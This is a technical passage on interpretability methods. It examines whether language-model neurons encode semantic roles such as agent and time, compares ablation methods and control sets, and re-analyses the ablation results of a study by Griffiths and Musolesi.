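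Errors in the automatic labels can make any of these other properties look more like role selectivity. If the parser mistakenly labelled "the window" in "The window broke" as an agent because it is the subject, a subject neuron would look even more like an agent neuron. More data would not help, because the errors would follow the same pattern.

### Whether language models represent who did what to whom

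Many of these cues are useless in sentences where either party could plausibly have done the action. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses such sentences to test BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, none of which was trained on role labels.

Their first experiment compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with its reversal, "The author saved the lawyer". The passive keeps the roles and changes the grammar, while the reversal does the opposite. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the sentences, taken at the final full stop or, in BERT, at a special summary token. In all four models, the original was more similar to the reversal than to the passive. When 117 people rated the same kinds of pairs, they found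 the passive more similar. Vocabulary may explain part of the models' result, because the passive adds "was" and "by" while the reversal uses the same words as the original.

Overall similarity could also hide a few units that track roles, so Denning and colleagues searched for them in a second experiment. They wrote 1,200 sentences using 12 structures, including passives and clefts such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier on ten of the structures to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones, then tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95% interval of 59% to 67%, but accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were held out. In comparison, 70.3% of people rated same-role pairs as more similar.

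A classifier using the attention weights of a single head in BERT did better, reaching 79%. In most structures, this head's attention from the verb went more to the agent than to the recipient. So at least one model extracts information about roles, even if that information has little influence on its sentence vectors. The test covered only BERT, because the other models cannot attend to later words.

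The other models could still have role information despite their low scores. Suppose a unit had a value of +1 whenever the man was the giver and −1 whenever the woman was. The difference between two sentences would be 0 if the roles matched, and +2 or −2 if they did not, depending on which sentence came first. A linear classifier has only one cut-off here, so it cannot separate 0 from both +2 and −2. Even with this perfect unit, it would get at most 75% right unless the order of the sentences was informative. The scores also come from the residual stream at a single token, and Denning and colleagues did not test individual feed-forward neurons.

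In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more directly and got a very different result. They trained linear classifiers to read from the residual stream whether a given person was the agent or the patient. They varied role and word order separately, and tested the classifiers on noun pairs absent from the training data. Accuracy was close to perfect in Qwen3.6-27B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. Large models therefore contain role information that does not depend on particular words or positions. The four small models have fewer parameters than even GPT-2 Small, so neither study settles the question for them.

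### Stimuli that separate the explanations

A researcher could test the published neurons on constructed sentences, which also avoids parser errors because the roles are known in advance. The first table shows how active a possible agent neuron should be on "the dog" under each of five explanations when the model sees no question.

| Sentence | Role of "the dog" | Agent role | Subject | Early position | Follows "by" | The word "dog", or animacy |
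|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the child | Agent | Undecided | High | High | Low | High |
| The dog was bitten by the child | Theme | Undecided | High | High | Low | High |
| The child bit the dog | Theme | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| The child was bitten by the dog | Agent | High | Low | Low | High | High |
| The child was sitting by the dog | Location | Low | Low | Low | High | High |
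| It was the child that the dog bit | Agent | Probably high | High | Low | Low | High |

The obvious test is to reverse the roles, as in the first and third sentences, but this also changes the noun's position and whether it is the grammatical subject. The passive helps avoid these changes, although the first two sentences must give identical activations on "the dog" because the model has not yet reached the verb. The most informative pair is "bitten by the dog" and "sitting by the dog". Only the verb differs, making the dog an agent in the first and a landmark in the second. The last sentence helps distinguish a neuron that responds to subjects from one that responds to early positions. The role there is only "probably" settled because the sentence could still continue "that the dog was bitten by".

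Replacing the dog with a lorry tests whether a neuron responds to agents or to living things. An agent neuron should be more active on "the lorry" in "The child was hit by the lorry" than in "The child was standing by the lorry", while a neuron for living things should be inactive on "the lorry" in both. Each comparison needs many nouns and verbs, because a neuron that responds to a particular verb, such as "bitten", could otherwise look like an agent neuron.

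Questions need their own set. The next table does the same for a possible time neuron and three explanations.

| Question | Sentence | Phrase measured | Time role | The question word "when" | The word "yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did someone cut something? | The baker cut the bread yesterday | yesterday | High | High | High |
| On what day did someone cut something? | The baker cut the bread yesterday | yesterday | High | Low | High |
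| None | The baker cut the bread yesterday | yesterday | High | Low | High |
| When did someone cut something? | The baker cut the bread yesterday | the bread | Low | High | Low |
| None | The baker remembered yesterday | yesterday | Low | Low | High |

The equivalent for agents is to ask "Who bit someone?" and "What bit someone?" about the same dog, which changes the question word but not the role. Asking "Who did someone bite?" keeps "who" but changes the role to theme.

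Real neurons will probably fall between these columns, so the size of each difference matters more than whether a neuron passes. Suppose a neuron's activation on "the dog" is 2.0 after "bitten by", 1.5 after "sitting by" and 0.2 in "The child bit the dog". Comparing only the passive and active sentences would suggest an agent effect of 1.8. The matched pair, "bitten by" and "sitting by", differs by only 0.5, so the role accounts for just that much of the effect and the neuron responds mainly to "by".

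## How to test whether the neurons are used: ablation and its controls

A neuron may pass every test with constructed sentences and still have no effect on the model's answers, so researchers also ablate it, replacing its activation with another value. The result depends on which value they use, whether they retrain the model afterwards, and which other neurons they use for comparison.

### Four ways to replace an activation

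If $a_i(x)$ is a neuron's activation on input $x$ and $\tilde a_i$ is its replacement, the output of the feed-forward block changes by $(\tilde a_i - a_i(x))\,v_i$. The common methods differ only in the replacement:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero ablation:}\quad & \tilde a_i = 0\\
\text{mean ablation:}\quad & \tilde a_i = \tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_k a_i(x_k)\\
\text{resample ablation:}\quad & \tilde a_i = a_i(x_k),\ \text{with } x_k \text{ drawn at random}\\
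\text{activation patching:}\quad & \tilde a_i = a_i(x'),\ \text{with } x' \text{ chosen to differ from } x \text{ in one way}
\end{aligned}
$$

Zero ablation measures how the model performs when the neuron contributes nothing. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only its information about the current input. Resample ablation gives the model information about the wrong input. Activation patching tests whether the neuron carries one particular difference between two inputs to the output.

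The choice matters for a selective neuron. The table uses the invented agent neuron from earlier, which has an activation of 2.0 on agents and 0.1 on everything else. If agents make up 20.8% of phrases, its mean activation is about 0.5.

| Method | Change on agents | Change on other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Mean | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Resample | −1.9 in 79% of cases, otherwise none | +1.9 in 21% of cases, otherwise none |

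Zero ablation barely affects other phrases. Mean ablation adds a little false evidence that each of them is an agent, so it could impair the model's handling of other roles and make the neuron look less specific to agents.

The methods also disturb the model by different amounts. For a neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change in activation is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ for zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ for resampling. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) tested these methods on randomly chosen attention neurons, most of which have activations centred on zero. With half of these neurons ablated in the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% with zero ablation, 50% with mean ablation and 18% to 27% with resampling. Setting each neuron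 to its most common value did the least harm (51%). The different amounts of disturbance may partly explain these results. The resampled activations came from random characters, random tokens and generated text, so resampling from real sentences might do less damage. The ranking may also differ for feed-forward neurons, because GELU makes their activations asymmetric.

Patching needs two inputs whose tokens line up. "When did someone cut something?" and "Where did someone cut something?" differ by one word, and for "The baker cut the bread yesterday in the kitchen" they have different answers. Let $m$ be the start score of "yesterday" minus the start score of "in". Suppose $m$ is 2.0 for the "when" question and −1.0 for the "where" question. If copying a neuron's activations from the "when" run into the "where" run raises $m$ to −0.4, the neuron has recovered a fifth of the difference:

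$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{where}}}{m_{\text{when}} - m_{\text{where}}} = \frac{-0.4+1.0}{2.0+1.0} = 0.2 .$$

A neuron that encodes only the question word would also pass this patching test, so the sentences used for patching need to be chosen as carefully as those used to measure selectivity.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A group of neurons is necessary for a role if the model handles the role worse without it. It is sufficient if the model can still handle the role when the other candidate neurons are removed. Patching can test both within a pair of inputs. Copying "where" activations into the "when" run tests necessity, and copying "when" activations into the "where" run tests sufficiency.

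A neuron can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose the model chooses "the baker" as the agent when at least 1.0 is added to its score, and not otherwise. If two neurons each add 1.2, either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If each adds 0.6, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

To show that a group of neurons is used for agents in particular, researchers also have to score the model on the other roles after ablating the group. A neuron that helps the model find where any phrase begins could be necessary for identifying agents, but removing it would also make the model worse at identifying times and locations.

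### Ablating before or after fine-tuning

Griffiths and Musolesi used two ablation procedures. In retrain ablation, which they used on their own four models, they set the weights of the selected neurons to zero after pre-training, then fine-tuned the model on QA-SRL and tested it. When they repeated the work on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of public language models, they kept the model frozen, trained only the part that produces the answer, removed the neurons and tested again without further training. They chose this no-retrain method because fine-tuning the larger models for every ablation would have taken far more computing time.

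Retrain ablation tests whether a model needs a neuron to *learn* the role, while no-retrain ablation tests whether it needs the neuron to *use* role information that is already there. The results can easily disagree. A finished model may rely heavily on a neuron that other neurons could have replaced during fine-tuning, in which case no-retrain ablation would do a lot of harm and retrain ablation would do none.

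Fine-tuning can also change what a neuron does. Griffiths and Musolesi used centred kernel alignment to compare their models before and after fine-tuning. This similarity measure equals 1 when two sets of activations match apart from rotation and overall scale. It was between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed similar. A deep neuron that was selective for time after pre-training may therefore have a different function in the fine-tuned model, and retrain ablation would not show whether the fine-tuned model uses it.

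Retrain ablation also compares two separately trained models, which would differ somewhat even without an ablation, so it needs several training runs with the neurons and several without them. No-retrain ablation avoids this variation because it compares the same trained model with and without the neurons.

### Whether a zeroed neuron stays dead

Retrain ablation works as intended only if the neurons stay off during fine-tuning. Griffiths and Musolesi write that they set the neurons' weights to zero, but they don't specify which weights. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows why it matters which weights they zeroed.

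For one token, let $z = x\cdot k_i + b_i$ be the neuron's input, $a_i = \mathrm{GELU}(z)$ its activation, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. The chain rule gives

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = a_i\, g, \qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = (g\cdot v_i)\,\mathrm{GELU}'(z)\,x, \qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = (g\cdot v_i)\,\mathrm{GELU}'(z) .
$$

If the input weights, bias and output weights are all zero, then $a_i = 0$ and $g\cdot v_i = 0$, so all three gradients are zero on every token. The optimiser, AdamW, also shrinks weights slightly at each step, but this leaves zero weights at zero, so the neuron is permanently dead.

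If only the input weights and bias are zero, the activation is still zero at first, but $g\cdot v_i$ generally is not. The slope of GELU at zero is 0.5, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = 0.5\,(g\cdot v_i)\,x ,$$

and the first training step starts to revive the neuron. (With ReLU it would stay dead, because standard software treats the slope at zero as zero.)

| Weights set to zero | Activation at the start | What happens in fine-tuning |
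|---|---|---|
| Input, bias and output | 0 | Stays dead |
| Input and bias | 0 | Can learn a new response, with its old output vector |
| Output only | Unchanged | Keeps its selectivity and can learn a new output vector |
| Input and output, but not bias | Constant | Can recover, unless the constant is zero |

Depending on the training, a neuron might barely recover or recover completely. In the Medium model, the learning rate was 0.00001, and AdamW changes each weight by at most roughly that much per step. After 1,000 steps in a consistent direction, each input weight could reach about 0.01. With 768 normalised inputs of typical size 1, the neuron's input $z$ could range from about 0.3, if the weights are unrelated to the inputs, to 7.7, if they align perfectly.

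A small ablation effect could mean that the model did not need the neurons or that training restored them. Setting their activations to zero on every forward pass, including during training, would rule out the second explanation.

### Controls, from weakest to strongest

Researchers have to compare the harm from ablating role-selective neurons with the harm from ablating other neurons. Each control in the table rules out an explanation that the control above it does not.

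| Comparison neurons | Explanation addressed | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from anywhere in the model | Removing that many neurons always does harm | The selected neurons are in more sensitive layers |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | Some layers are more sensitive | The selected neurons are more active or variable |
| Also matched in activity and variance | Bigger activations cause bigger disturbances | The selection method favours generally important neurons for another reason |
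| Selected by the same method for another role | Any neurons the method selects would do the same harm | The neurons respond to a cue that goes with the role, such as being the subject |

Griffiths and Musolesi used random neurons as a control in GPT-2 and Pythia but reported no control for their own four models. Removing random neurons can show only that the selected ones matter more than average, not that they matter for one role in particular. The near-zero effects of removing random neurons therefore don't confirm role-specificity, although Griffiths and Musolesi write that they do.

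Matching on variance is especially important because PCA favours high-variance neurons unless researchers standardise the activations. In the earlier two-neuron example, the noisy neuron has a variance of 9.25 and the clear one 0.5. The noisy neuron separates agents much less well, but if the two output vectors are equally long, mean-ablating it moves the residual stream about 4.3 times as far as mean-ablating the clear one. Compared with typical random neurons, the noisy neuron would look important for agents mainly because its variance is high.

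Matching neurons one at a time may not be enough, since PCA also tends to select neurons that vary together. A better quantity to match is the average squared disturbance from removing the whole set $S$:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in S} (\tilde a_i - a_i)\,v_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose 20 neurons have equal variances and the same output vector. If each pair has a correlation of 0.24, the average reported for same-role neurons, then $D$ under mean ablation is 5.6 times as large as it would be if the neurons were uncorrelated. Real output vectors differ, so the true factor would probably be smaller.

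*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how misleading random controls can be. The study looked for units that were highly active on all of four unrelated prompts, without reference to any concept. (A unit here is a single channel in any of a model's weight matrices, including those for attention.) In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of these units, or 0.0072% of the total, reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.3% to zero, while zeroing 90 random units left it at 70.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. If someone had labelled these units "agent neurons", a random control would have seemed to confirm the label.

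Zeroing a random set of neurons can also reduce accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, it left accuracy on the knowledge test almost unchanged (82.4%, compared with 82.1%) but reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 94.2% to 63.8%. Researchers therefore need to compare the selected neurons with many random sets on the same task.

### Matched controls in practice

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) matched its control sets on both layer and activity. The models take speech as well as text, and had to judge whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. Five of eight models were reliable enough to analyse. For each model and type of input, Zhao and colleagues took 15 recordings per group that the model had classified correctly and confidently. They then selected the feed-forward neurons whose activation frequency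 differed most between the groups, up to 0.5% of the total for each group.

Each selected set of neurons was zeroed, and the effect was compared with that of zeroing 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Seven of the 24 selected sets had a significantly larger effect than the random sets in the expected direction. Zeroing the four strongest moved the log-odds of answering "impaired" by 1.6 to 2.6, compared with an average of at most 0.17 for random sets.

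For the eight strongest sets, they then drew 20 more control sets, also matched on how often the neurons were active and on their average activation. Six of the eight still passed. The table shows five of the comparisons. A positive number is a shift towards "impaired".

| Model and input | Neurons more active on | Effect of removing them | Activity-matched sets (mean ± standard deviation) | Passed |
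|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Healthy | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o, speech | Impaired | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 | Yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 | Yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech | Healthy | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 | No |
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 | No |

Removing equally active neurons often had a substantial effect, in one case larger than that of the selected neurons and in the opposite direction. The evidence for the four strongest sets became much weaker as a result, with corrected p-values rising from at most 0.002 to 0.040. The test treats the selected set as one more draw from the $K$ control sets and asks how unusual it would be:

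$$t = \frac{x-\bar y}{s_y\sqrt{1+1/K}} .$$

Here $x$ is the effect of the selected set, and $\bar y$ and $s_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the control sets' effects. For MiniCPM-o in the table, this gives $t = -2.3$ and a p-value of about 0.03.

The alternative, comparing the selected set with the average control one recording at a time, is much too lenient because it takes the number of test examples as the sample size instead of the number of control sets. Any two sets of neurons affect individual recordings differently, so when Zhao and colleagues applied this test to the random sets themselves, 75% to 95% of them came out significant.

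The whole effect may not come from the difference between healthy and impaired speakers. However, some activity-matched neurons also distinguish the groups, so using them as a control may remove part of a real effect.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) used many more control sets but matched them only on size. The study looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, that respond to elements of Python. To find neurons that respond to "for" loops, it compared each neuron's average activation on the word "for" in real loops with its average activation on the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. It divided the difference by the neuron's normal spread at that kind of position and selected the top 5% of neurons (7,373).

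Wilam then set these neurons to zero and measured the model's loss at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. For 16 elements of the language, removing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70) than the average rise from removing 200 random sets. A rise of 0.40 nats means that the model's probability for the correct token falls to about two thirds of its former value.

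The random effects had a long tail because a few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily. Their spread kept growing with more draws, so Wilam did not use it as a unit of measurement. Wilam tested the 16 elements one at a time against 320 random sets. Ablating the selected neurons did more harm than ablating any of the random sets for only eight elements. A test with only a few random sets could easily miss the large effects in the tail.

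The most useful comparison for role neurons came from changing the selection method. When Wilam calculated each neuron's normal spread across all positions together, instead of separately for each kind of position, the median effect of ablation rose from 0.40 to 0.73 nats. This less careful method had selected neurons whose activations were large only because of their position in the prompt, and Wilam notes that ablating larger activations tends to have a larger effect. A larger effect is therefore not evidence of a better selection. The random sets were not matched on activity, so activation size could also account for some of the 0.40.

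### The role-by-role matrix

The most direct test of specificity removes the neurons for each role in turn and scores every role each time. Each entry in the resulting matrix is

$$M_{rs} = \mathrm{F1}_s(\text{without the neurons for role } r) - \mathrm{F1}_s(\text{intact model}) .$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Neurons removed | Agent F1 | Time F1 | Location F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −8 | −1 | −1 |
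| Time | −6 | −7 | −6 |
| Location | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Matched random | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent neurons are specific to agents, because removing them harms performance on agents much more than on other roles, and more than removing the random set does. Removing the time neurons harms performance on every role, so reporting only the −7 for time would be misleading. The location neurons seem to matter equally for times and locations.

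A full matrix has a row for each ablated group of neurons and a column for each role tested. Comparisons along a row can mislead because the roles may differ in difficulty. If the intact model already scores close to zero on locations, for instance, removing neurons can hardly lower the score. Comparisons down a column avoid this problem because the role and test examples stay the same and only the neurons change, so neurons selected for other roles are a good control. Ablating a role-specific group should hurt its own role more than it hurts other roles, and more than ablating the other groups does.

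Ablation should have some effect on other roles, because phrases in a sentence compete to be the answer. Removing evidence for "the baker" can make the model choose "the bread" more often, which would improve the score for themes.

An ablation can also change which answers a model prefers without making it worse at telling them apart. In the four strongest cases in Zhao and colleagues' study, a constant shift towards one answer accounted for 61% to 91% of the average squared change in log-odds, and the models still ranked the recordings in much the same order. Similarly, if an ablation made a model that identifies roles favour phrases late in the sentence, the model would get worse at finding agents and could get better at finding times, even if the neurons were unrelated to either role. Reporting the difference in score between the right answer and its closest rival, by position as well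 as role, would help to reveal such a shift.

Griffiths and Musolesi published only the diagonal of the matrix, for four roles, and the change in overall F1 after each ablation. Overall F1 roughly indicates the average effect on the other roles, but harm to one role can cancel an improvement in another.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A model can use a neuron even if removing it changes no answers. Suppose a model scores the correct answer, "the baker", 1.6 above its closest rival, and two agent neurons each contribute 1.0 to that lead. Removing either neuron cuts the lead to 0.6, so the answer stays correct, but removing both puts "the baker" 0.4 behind. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would reveal each neuron's contribution, and removing both would show that the model depends on them together.

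Self-repair is harder to detect because other parts of the model change their behaviour in response to the ablation. Later neurons read the residual stream, so a missing contribution can make some of them more active. If $\Delta a_j$ is the change in a later neuron $j$, the change in a token's start score is approximately

$$\Delta s = -a_i\,(v_i\cdot w_{\mathrm{start}}) + \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \Delta a_j\,(v_j\cdot w_{\mathrm{start}}) ,$$

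ignoring attention and normalisation. If the direct loss is 1.0 and later neurons add back 0.7, the ablation shows an effect of only 0.3. To separate the two, researchers can hold later neurons at their original activations while they remove the earlier one.

Normalisation can cause some repair by itself. Suppose the stream has a squared length of 10 and a neuron's contribution, at right angles to the rest, has a squared length of 2. Removing the contribution leaves a squared length of 8. When the model rescales the stream to a standard length, what remains is $\sqrt{10/8}$ times as large as it would have been with the neuron present, or about 12% larger, which can offset some of the loss.

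Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, may encourage such backups. Griffiths and Musolesi used a dropout rate of 5% for their Tiny model and 10% for the others. But Pochinkov and colleagues cite earlier evidence of redundancy even in transformers trained without dropout.

Neurons in a selected group can also have opposing effects. In Zhao and colleagues' study, removing the top 0.5% of one model's "healthy" neurons raised the average probability of "impaired" by 0.27. Removing the top 1%, which included those neurons, raised it by only 0.06. Testing several group sizes helps avoid mistaking such cancellation for evidence that the model doesn't use the neurons.

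### Harm from unusual activations

Ablation can also make a neuron look more useful than it is. Suppose a neuron's activation averages about 3.0 across phrases, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It carries almost no information about roles, but setting it to zero moves it 30 standard deviations from its normal value. Later layers then receive a stream unlike any they had in training and may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation avoids this problem because it typically changes the activation by only about 0.1.

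Mean ablation can also give a neuron an unusual value. The agent neuron with activations of 2.0 and 0.1, for example, never takes its mean value of 0.5. Resampling gives each neuron a value it does take, but if researchers draw the values for several neurons from different inputs, the combination may never occur. Drawing them all from the same input preserves the normal relationships among the neurons.

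An effect that appears under all three ablation methods is more convincing than one that appears under only one, but it still doesn't prove that the neurons serve a particular role. When Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of their 90 highly active units with the units' averages, accuracy fell to zero on all four tests, as it had with zero ablation. The model depended on the units' exact values at each token, but it did so for everything from mathematics to programming, so the result doesn't tie them to any one role.

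Scaling a neuron's activation both up and down can further test whether the model uses it. If the model treats the activation as evidence that a phrase is an agent, modest amplification should raise the scores of agent phrases and weakening should lower them. Ji and colleagues scaled their units in two Qwen2.5 models and found that performance fell steeply in both directions, which fits a general disturbance better than a loss of evidence for any one concept. Even a change in the expected direction needs a control. Zhao and colleagues shifted the selected neurons' activations and steadily moved their models' decisions towards one answer, but after correction for multiple tests, this worked no better than shifts of the same size in random directions.

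## What ablation showed in small models

Griffiths and Musolesi tested four roles, one at a time. For each role, they removed the neurons they had selected for it from each of their four pretrained models, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, on the role whose neurons they had removed.

| Neurons removed and role tested | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
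|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

They conclude that time neurons matter at every size, while agent neurons help the small models but interfere in the larger ones. They think larger models develop redundant or badly coordinated representations of agents, so removing some of them improves the model. They suggest that the models either have no specialised neurons for locations and manners or spread this information widely. They acknowledge that each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run. Most figures also depend on one or two answers.

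### Recovering the number of answers

Griffiths and Musolesi do not state how many examples they used in this experiment, but their percentages indicate 500. The following arithmetic is not in their paper. They published 20 scores for all roles together, covering each model before and after each ablation, and all 20 are multiples of 0.2%, or one answer in 500. With 500 examples, the published shares of each role give 104 agents, 41 times and 28 locations. They did not publish a share for manner, but 26 is the only number of examples that fits its scores.

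Every score for a single role then matches a whole number of correct answers. The table shows the number before and after the ablation.

| Role | Examples | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 104 | 3 → 0 | 14 → 12 | 13 → 15 | 10 → 25 |
| Time | 41 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 4 | 10 → 9 | 5 → 3 |
| Location | 28 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Manner | 26 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

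F1 normally gives partial credit, so a few partly correct answers would produce totals that are not whole. Since the totals here are whole numbers, the experiment probably counted each answer as right or wrong, although the paper calls the score F1.

### Which changes are larger than chance

Some answers would change between two fine-tuning runs even if the missing neurons were irrelevant. The sign test checks whether the changes are more one-sided than coin flips would be. It ignores every answer that stayed right or stayed wrong. If $m$ answers changed and the smaller group (gains or losses) contains $k$ of them, the two-sided p-value is

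$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\Big/2^{m} ,$$

with a maximum of 1. Griffiths and Musolesi published only net changes, so $m$ is unknown, but it is still possible to calculate the strongest and weakest cases.

For time neurons, the largest change in any model is a net loss of two answers out of 41. Even if that model lost two answers and gained none, p = 0.5. A loss of one answer gives p = 1. Pooling all four models gives slightly stronger evidence, with p = 0.03 if they lost six answers and gained none, but p would be 0.07 if they lost seven and gained one. Pooling also treats the models as independent, although they all answered the same 41 questions. The four changes are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. These results are at most a hint that time neurons matter.

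The agent results in the three smaller models are no stronger. The Tiny model lost three correct answers, which gives p = 0.25 at best. The Small model lost two and the Base model gained two, which gives p = 0.5 at best for each. The claimed switch from helpful to interfering between the Small and Base models is based on those four answers.

By contrast, the Medium model's gain of 15 agents is probably too large to come from the choice of examples. The intact model identified only ten agents correctly, so the ablated model can have lost at most ten and gained 25, which gives p = 0.017 on a sign test. If it lost none and gained 15, p = 0.00006. The first result would not survive a correction for 16 comparisons, but it requires the ablated model to have missed every agent the intact model found. The sign test cannot show whether the gain came from removing the neurons or from other differences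 between the two fine-tuning runs.

The zeros for location and manner are mostly uninformative. The four intact models together got two of 112 location answers right and one of 104 manner answers. An ablation cannot lower a score of zero, so these results would look the same whether or not the neurons mattered. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bar, based on a normal approximation, shrinks to zero when a model gets every question wrong. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals in their simulations contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to 12% for a score of 0 out of 28.

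Researchers using other methods have found compact mechanisms for semantic roles, for example in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas), so it would be premature to conclude that some roles lack them.

### Effects on the other roles

Griffiths and Musolesi published no separate scores for the other roles, but subtracting the change on the targeted role from the change in the total gives the combined effect on those roles. Each cell in the table gives the change in correct answers on the targeted role, followed by the change on everything else.

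| Neurons removed | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −3, −2 | −2, −4 | +2, −3 | +15, +14 |
| Time | −1, −4 | −2, +1 | −1, 0 | −2, +7 |
| Location | 0, 0 | 0, −6 | 0, +2 | 0, +6 |
| Manner | +1, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, +6 | +1, +22 |

Removing the agent neurons from the Medium model produced almost as many extra correct answers on other roles as on agents, though accuracy rose more on agents, by 14.4 points compared with 3.5 on other roles. Removing the *manner* neurons added 22 correct answers on other roles and only one on manner. The improvement was therefore not limited to agents or to agent neurons.

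The published results by role omit theme, the most common role, which accounts for about 279 of the 500 examples. Theme phrases are often the main competitors of agent phrases. The models seem to have been very bad at themes, since on the 301 examples that were themes or minor roles, the intact models got only 6, 11, 13 and 11 right, from the smallest model to the largest. Some of the Medium model's gains on other roles may be on themes, but the published figures do not show how many.

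Griffiths and Musolesi also think that the Medium model's time neurons suppress more frequent roles, because removing them lowered the score on time but raised the overall score. The model lost two correct answers on time and gained seven on other roles. Removing the location neurons also gained six correct answers, with no change on location, so the result does not need an explanation specific to time neurons.

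### One intact run for every comparison

All four ablations of a model appear to share the same intact run as their baseline, so if that run went unusually badly, every ablation would seem to help. The Medium model's results fit this explanation, with 27 correct answers in the intact run and 56, 33, 32 and 50 in the ablated runs. Even if the ablations had no effect, the intact run would score lowest of the five one time in five. The Small model shows the opposite pattern, which an unusually good intact run could explain. Its intact run had 31 correct answers, and its ablated runs had 25, 25, 30 and 29.

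Fine-tuning runs can differ by this much or more. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 12 and 18 points on three tasks and below 0.2 on two others. On the least stable task, pairs of runs gave the same answer to only 72% of questions on average.

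*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the random seed affected a 35-billion-parameter model more than any change it tested to the data or training recipe. Detecting this took one extra training run, which the paper recommends doing before any ablations. The same check would have taken Griffiths and Musolesi little time, since fine-tuning took about an hour for the two smaller models and ten hours for the largest.

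There is some evidence that these models are more stable than that. In the main experiment, the F1 of the fully fine-tuned models varied by only 0.4 to 0.7 points across five seeds. But those models were far better at the task than the ones in the ablation experiment, which may not be as stable.

### The unexplained gap in scores

The intact models in the ablation experiment scored a small fraction of what the same architectures scored after full fine-tuning. Both rows below are percentages over all roles.

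| Experiment | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Intact model in the ablation experiment | 2.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

Griffiths and Musolesi say that the scores for individual roles differ from overall F1 because each role has fewer examples. That makes a score less precise but does not systematically lower it. The second row also covers all 500 examples, and a model with an F1 of 65.8% would usually score within a few points of that on a random sample of that size.

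Counting only exact matches would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A Medium model with 5.4% exact matches could reach 65.8% F1 only if its other answers averaged about 64% partial credit, which would be extraordinarily high. The scoring difference also would not obviously explain why the Medium model falls from first place to third. A more likely explanation is that Griffiths and Musolesi fine-tuned the models in the ablation experiment for much less time or on much less data, but the paper does not mention this.

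If so, the experiment measured how the models begin to learn the task. Answers can improve quickly at this stage, so a run that happened to learn slightly faster could get many more answers right on several roles at once. This would fit the Medium model's results, where removing either agent or manner neurons roughly doubled the total. It would also make the results weak evidence of how a competent model uses these neurons.

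### GPT-2 and Pythia

Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the work on five public models, this time using ablation without retraining, five seeds and a random control. The numbers are changes in F1 on the targeted role, in points, with what appears to be the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | Role | Selected neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
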